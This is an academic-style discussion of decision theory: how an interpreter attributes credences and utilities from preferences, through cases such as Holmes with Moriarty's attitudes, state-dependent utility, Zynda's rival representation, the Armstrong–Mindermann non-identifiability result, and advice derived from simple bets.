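An interpreter can reasonably decline to attribute a particular credence or utility to someone if no value for it predicts her choices better than chance or a simple habit would, and if her speech, emotions and inferences don't support any value either. For example, the interpreter might say nothing about how much she wants to visit Rome. Concluding that she has no beliefs or desires about other things would be justified only if almost everything she said and did were similarly disordered.

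Lewis and Davidson disagree about attributing beliefs and desires to a severely disordered person. Davidson held that an interpreter can identify attitudes, even irrational ones, only against a rational background, which would be missing here. Lewis allowed that a "madman" could have ordinary beliefs and desires that don't affect him in the ordinary way, because he is in the states that play the usual roles of those beliefs and desires in other people. If credence is primitive, severe disorder might show only that the interpreter lacks enough evidence to tell what the person believes.

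The interpreter should therefore distinguish between having no reason to attribute a desire and having a reason to say that the person lacks it. The interpreter can't tell from Vic's choices which holiday he wants. He may have no view, or he may have a strong view and be too anxious to act on it. If he says that he wants to go to Rome, and is disappointed whenever the coin comes down for Lima, the interpreter can attribute that desire to him even though it doesn't affect his choices.

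## Testing an attribution and using it to give advice

An interpreter can test an attribution of credences and utilities by checking whether it reproduces the person's preferences. An attribution can reproduce all of them and still be wrong, even when the preferences satisfy every axiom.

### Holmes with Moriarty's attitudes

Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences still satisfy the axioms, the theorem assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow. These fit everything he would choose but no longer describe what he thinks or wants.

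One could object that nobody's preferences could fail so completely to match their beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds a claim about how minds work that isn't part of the theorem. Strict constructivists make the claim true by definition, so for them Holmes hasn't acquired Moriarty's attitudes. A realist might say only that such a complete mismatch would be rare. Smaller mismatches are common, as when a woman who has just learned that her bus no longer stops outside the library keeps walking there every morning for a week, as if she still believed it did.

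### When money is worth more in the rain

After the blow, Holmes no longer maximises expected utility. But a theorem can also misdescribe someone who does.

Ruth's neighbour Nora has a leaking roof, so any sum of money is worth three times as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. She thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely.

| | Ruth | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.75 | 0.5 |
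| Utility of £100 on a wet day | 1 | 1.5 |
| Utility of £100 on a dry day | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of £100 if it rains | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Value of £100 if it stays dry | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the utilities of all other sums differ in the same way, Nora and Ruth have identical preferences among bets on the weather. Nora still satisfies state independence, since she prefers more money to less whatever the weather. So an interpreter who uses Savage's theorem, which allows only utilities that stay the same from state to state, attributes to Nora a credence of 0.75 in rain.

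The same construction works for any agent with a standard representation. Let p be her probability function, and let q be any other probability function that gives positive probability to every state that p does. If the interpreter replaces p(s) with q(s) and multiplies the utility of each outcome in state s by p(s)/q(s), every act keeps its expected utility, since q(s) × p(s)/q(s) = p(s). The new credences can reverse the agent's opinions. A credence of 0.25 in rain would fit Ruth's bets if £100 had a utility of 3 on a wet day and 1/3 on a dry one.

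Giving both women new evidence wouldn't reveal the difference. Suppose both see a barometer fall, which is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Ruth's odds on rain go from 3:1 to 9:1. Nora's go from 1:1 to 3:1, but money is still worth three times as much to her in the rain, so she also bets as if the odds were 9:1. The interpreter would learn more by having Nora's roof mended. If neither had seen the barometer fall, Nora would then be indifferent between the two bets, while Ruth would still prefer the bet on rain.

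### Zynda's rival numbers

Ruth and Nora clearly have different beliefs. In 2000 Zynda described a rival representation that may not describe a different mind at all. It replaces each probability p(E) with

b(E) = 9 × p(E) + 1

and ranks acts by adding up b(E) × u − u over the events on which they yield their outcomes, where u is the utility of the outcome. This gives the same ranking as expected utility, because

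Σ [b(E) × u − u] = Σ [(9 × p(E) + 1) × u − u] = 9 × Σ p(E) × u.

Ruth's credences of 0.75 and 0.25 become 7.75 and 3.25. Her bet on rain pays £100, which has a utility of 1, so the new rule values the bet at 7.75 − 1 = 6.75. An event that is certain has a b of 10, so £60 for certain, with a utility of 0.75, is worth 7.5 − 0.75 = 6.75. She is still indifferent between the two.

The function b isn't a probability function, because its values for rain and no rain add up to 11, while its value for "rain or no rain" is 10. It also can't be used in the ordinary expected utility formula, because £60 for certain would be worth 7.5 if the interpreter treated certainty as one event and 8.25 if they divided it into rain and no rain. Subtracting u once for each event removes this discrepancy.

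Zynda suggested that only the features that all such representations share are real. He concluded that degree of belief is purely ordinal. On his view, it would be a fact about Ruth that she thinks rain is more likely than no rain, but not that she thinks it is three times as likely.

Meacham and Weisberg think that a purely ordinal view of credences gives up too much. Someone who can stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien will choose immediately, but she may hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that her credences are much further apart in the first case. The size of the gap can also affect what she chooses, since habit might settle the choice when her credences are nearly equal but not when they are very different. A purely ordinal view also can't make sense of one person being more confident of something than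 another, a difference that helps explain why only one of them will assert it.

### Different notation or different psychology

Elliott's undated draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a way to accept b without giving up these facts. People usually measure length on scales where the length of a whole is the sum of the lengths of its parts. They could instead label a rod of m metres with the number 10^m. Joining rods of one and two metres, labelled 10 and 100, would then give a rod labelled 1,000, so the numbers would multiply. Physicists would have to rewrite every law that involves length, but the rods wouldn't change. Joining rods corresponds to addition on only one of these scales, but it is still meaningful to say, on the ordinary scale, that the lengths add up.

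Similarly, b can express that Ruth is three times as confident of rain as of a dry day. Subtracting 1 from 7.75 and from 3.25 gives 6.75 and 2.25, whose ratio is 3, although the ratio of the original numbers is about 2.4.

Elliott proposes two conditions for a rival theory to be a rewriting of expected utility theory. It must have the same independent parts, so that any credences can go with any utilities, and these must determine the same preferences in every combination. Each part must also be the original part rewritten number by number, so that a credence of 0.75, for example, always becomes 7.75. He calls the resulting view structural realism. The table applies it to Ruth:

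| Representation | Rain | Dry | Certainty | Same psychology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, with expected utility | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | – |
| 10 × p, with expected utility | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | Yes |
| 9 × p + 1, with Zynda's rule | 7.75 | 3.25 | 10 | Yes |
| 10^p, with a rule that multiplies | 5.62 | 1.78 | 10 | Yes |
| √p, with a risk function that squares | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Nora's credences, with her utilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

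Nora's attitudes fail the second condition. £100 has one utility for Ruth but two for Nora, and no rule for converting a single number can produce both of Nora's. The representation with √p includes an attitude to risk, which could change while the credences stayed the same.

We can't always tell from the numbers alone whether a representation is a rewriting. Credences of about 0.56 in rain and 0.06 in a dry day also reproduce Ruth's bets if she takes the square root of each before weighing the prizes. If taking square roots is a fixed part of the formula for everyone, these numbers are only another scale. If it is an attitude of Ruth's that she could lose without becoming any more or less confident of rain, the new representation is a different claim about her. Elliott also allows a third reading, on which the unusual credence and the attitude to risk together make up what p describes, and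 0.56 alone isn't Ruth's credence.

This answers Zynda's puzzle well, since it is hard to say what would be different about Ruth if b were correct and p were not. But the answer assumes that credences and utilities are separate states that cause preferences. A constructivist denies this and counts all six rows as the same, because they give the same preferences. A realist still needs other evidence to tell Ruth from Nora.

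### Separating goals from errors

The interpreter's problem is harder if they don't know which mistakes the agent makes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied it in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. Different pairs can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose Ruth always chooses Rome over Oslo. She might:

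- want to go to Rome and choose what she wants most
- want to avoid Rome and choose what she wants least
- want nothing and choose Rome out of habit.

An interpreter can extend each explanation to cover everything Ruth would ever do. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. So knowing everything she would do doesn't rule out any account of what she wants.

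The second and third explanations can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated if complexity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any program for Ruth's planner and reward function also yields a program for her behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Adding a few lines to a program for the behaviour produces an absurd pair, such as a reward for doing whatever she does and a planner that maximises it, so this pair is about as simple as any pair can be. The true account of her desires and biases probably takes a longer program, because it contains information that her behaviour doesn't. Even if the true account were the simplest, reversing both its reward function and its planner would add only a few lines.

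The result depends on allowing every possible planner. An interpreter who assumes that people usually choose what they want can reject the second explanation immediately. The simplicity argument also leaves out differences of a few lines of code, and how many lines depends on the programming language. A language designed around human psychology might make the right account shorter than its rivals, but its designer would have built in the assumptions the interpreter needs.

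Later work explored how much an interpreter must assume. Rohin Shah and three co-authors tried to learn simulated agents' biases from their behaviour in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They assumed either that they knew the agents' rewards in some tasks or that the agents were close to optimal. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the method required an approximate model of planning, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. The work is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result, because it adds assumptions of the kind they said were necessary.

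What people say is behaviour too. Ruth might say that she would love to see Rome because she wants to avoid it and habitually says the opposite of what she wants. Her words are evidence of her desires only if the interpreter assumes that people are usually sincere, a modest assumption that Lewis's principle of charity supports. The result is therefore a serious problem for someone who hopes to derive desires from behaviour alone, but much less serious for a friend who already takes most of what Ruth says at face value.

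### Testing Ruth's credence in rain

An interpreter who has attributed a credence of 0.75 in rain to Ruth can test the attribution in several ways, such as predicting choices that played no part in the measurement. Her utilities for £12, £20 and £30 are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, so a bet that pays £30 if it rains and £12 if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.44. She should therefore prefer this bet to £20 for certain, whereas someone with the same utilities and a credence below 0.5 would take the £20. She should also prefer £30 for certain to the bet, but this is a weaker test because anyone who likes money would prefer the £30.

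The interpreter can also measure Ruth's credence in rain by comparing bets on rain with bets on lottery tickets. The figure of 0.75 came from the sums of money she valued as much as particular bets. If it is right, she should prefer a £100 bet on rain to the same bet on 74 tickets out of 100, but prefer a bet on 76 tickets to the bet on rain. If she switches at about 60 tickets instead, at least one of the methods has measured something besides her belief. The comparison with tickets doesn't depend on her utilities, so the interpreter has some reason to trust it more, unless she dislikes bets with unknown chances.

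A third test is to describe the same bet differently. Ruth might value a bet at £60 when the interpreter says she will win £100 if it rains, but at only £45 when they say she will win £100 unless it stays dry. The second description might have confused her, or made her think harder about dry weather. If her answers keep changing with the wording even after she sees that the bets are the same, the interpreter should give a range for her credence, or no figure at all. The attribution should also stay the same when the interpreter draws distinctions that don't matter to her, such as between winning new banknotes and winning old ones. If it changes, the interpreter has probably made a mistake.

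Holmes could pass all these tests. His preferences are as orderly as ever, so the attitudes he used to have will predict his new choices, and different ways of eliciting his preferences will give the same results. Nora could pass them too, as long as her roof still leaks and money is still worth three times as much to her when it rains. To find out what either of them believes, the interpreter needs evidence that doesn't come from their preferences. Holmes might say that the plan will endanger Adler, or be surprised to hear that she is safe. Nora might tell a friend that rain is as likely as not, and give the weather forecast as her reason.

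Such evidence is often vague. It could show that Nora isn't confident of rain, but it would rarely distinguish a credence of 0.5 from one of 0.55. So the interpreter may have to use what she says to choose between two explanations of her bets, and then use the bets to estimate her credence more precisely.

### Advice that nobody can use

Suppose a patient asks an adviser to help her choose between two treatments. Decision theory's standard advice is to take the one with the higher expected utility, given her own credences and utilities. If the adviser defines these by a representation theorem, she doesn't need the advice when she satisfies the axioms, because she already prefers that treatment. If she violates them, she has no credences or utilities to calculate with, so she can't follow the advice. The philosopher Michael Resnik made the first point in 1987. In a passage that Neth quotes,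 he wrote that people whose preferences fit a theorem "will already prefer what it would advise them to prefer".

Easwaran says the problem is that the orthodox view turns a norm into a conceptual necessity. If a calculation conflicts with the patient's preferences, the orthodox view implies that the adviser used someone else's credences and utilities. Realists can say that a patient who violates the axioms still has credences, but Neth points out that the standard theorems don't give the adviser a way to find them. He adds that the same problem arises for risk-weighted utility, where the adviser also needs to know the patient's risk function.

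Meacham and Weisberg argue that decision theory wouldn't help the patient choose by advising her to acquire credences and utilities, since either treatment maximises expected utility for some credences and utilities. Advising her to act *as if* she were maximising expected utility is no better. In their example, drinking a glass of single malt whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he pours it down the sink. A puritan who maximised expected utility would do the same, so Jones has followed the advice even though he has thrown away what he most wanted.

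Others, including Dreier and the philosopher Samir Okasha, accept that decision theory is only a theory of consistency. Neth says he has no decisive objection to this view but dislikes it because it makes the theory largely irrelevant to ordinary people, who almost always break some rule of rational choice.

However, advice to be consistent is useless only to someone who has already ranked everything, and it can be useful to someone whose preferences have gaps. Suppose Ruth has consistent preferences among simple bets but no view about a complicated insurance policy. If her preferences among the bets fix her credences and utilities, then only one way of ranking the policy against sums of money is consistent with expected utility. An adviser who works out that ranking tells her something she didn't know.

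### Advice from simple bets

Neth uses this idea to advise someone whose other preferences may be irrational. The adviser measures that person's beliefs from simple bets and applies those beliefs to more complicated choices.

In his example, an urn contains red, yellow and black marbles, and Ann would rather win a dollar if someone draws a red marble than if they draw a black one. Since she likes money, the adviser infers that she thinks red more likely than black. Ann then faces this choice:

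| | Red | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | $1 | $2 | $0 |
| Second option | $0 | $2 | $1 |

She believes that red or yellow is more likely than black or yellow, so by her own beliefs the first option gives her a better chance of winning at least $1. Both options give the same chance of winning $2. The first therefore stochastically dominates the second, and the adviser tells her to take it. The adviser doesn't need to assign numbers to her credences or know how much more she wants $2 than $1. The advice could change her choice, because Neth's axioms constrain only her simple bets and allow her to prefer the second option.

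The adviser should first check that Ann's bets are additive. Leo, who has Ellsberg's preferences, would also rather bet on red than on black. From this alone, an adviser might conclude that he thinks red more likely than black, and tell him that the second option is dominated. But he may only dislike unknown chances and think red and black equally likely, in which case neither option strictly dominates the other. The adviser could discover that Leo's bets are not additive by offering him one more choice, between bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", because Leo would choose "black or yellow".

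Easwaran asks why the preferences that define a person's credences and utilities should have authority over her other preferences, and not the reverse. A realist can answer that Ann is less likely to make a mistake about the simple bets, so they are better evidence of what she believes, and that what she believes should guide her harder choices. Constructivists can't give this answer, so they need some other reason to favour the simple bets.

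Ann's choice between a certain $1m and the gamble on $5m is more difficult. She knows the chances, so her beliefs aren't in question, and the advice depends on her utilities and the decision rule. If her utilities for $1m and $5m are 1 and 2, the gamble has the higher expected utility, but the certain $1m has the higher risk-weighted utility with squared weighting. Neth leaves the choice of rule to the adviser. An adviser who picks whichever rule fits all Ann's preferences will never find anything to correct, so the advice is again useless. To criticise a preference, the adviser needs a reason to think the rule is right for Ann besides its fit with her existing preferences.

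### Which preference to give up

Transitivity requires Ruth to give up at least one of the preferences in her cycle, but not any particular one. Unless one of those preferences was a simple mistake, she might ask which of the holidays would be better for her.

Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that Rome would be better than Oslo, 65 per cent confident that Oslo would be better than Lima, and 55 per cent confident that Lima would be better than Rome. These opinions are consistent, as they would be if she gave each possible ranking this probability:

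| Ranking, best first | Ruth's credence |
|---|---|
| Rome, Oslo, Lima | 45% |
| Lima, Rome, Oslo | 35% |
| Oslo, Lima, Rome | 20% |

If she prefers whichever holiday in each pair is more likely to be better, her preferences form a cycle even though her beliefs are coherent. She could break the cycle by giving up her preference for Lima over Rome, the one she is least confident in, which would leave the ranking she thinks most likely. But these percentages don't measure how much better one holiday might be than another. If Lima would be either slightly worse than Rome or far better, she might have good reason to rank it first.

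Nissan-Rozen's *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) shows that it can be hard to repair preferences in this way. The agent in the paper accepts transitivity, notices that his preferences violate it, and believes that some options are better than others whatever he prefers. It seems reasonable that how he changes his preferences should depend on his beliefs about which options are better. But if there are infinitely many options, and this dependence meets two conditions that Nissan-Rozen considers natural, he must end up indifferent between all the options except two.

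That would be a terrible repair for almost anyone. An agent who wants to avoid it could reject one of the conditions, or deny that anything other than his own preferences makes one option better than another. The result doesn't apply to Ruth's three holidays, so it gives her no reason to stop caring where she goes. But it counts against assuming that an agent can always restore consistency by consulting his beliefs about what is better.

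Ann can satisfy independence by taking the gamble on $5m instead of the certain $1m, or by taking the 11 per cent chance of $1m instead of the 10 per cent chance of $5m. The axiom doesn't determine which preference she should change, and many people in experiments left conflicts like hers unresolved. An adviser who knew how much she wanted $5m could recommend one of the changes, if she also accepted expected utility as the right rule for her. Without knowing this, the adviser can describe what each change would commit her to. If she gives up the certain $1m, she accepts a 1 per cent risk of winning nothing for a 10 per cent chance of an extra $4m. If she keeps it, she must refuse the same trade when her chance of winning anything is only 11 per cent.
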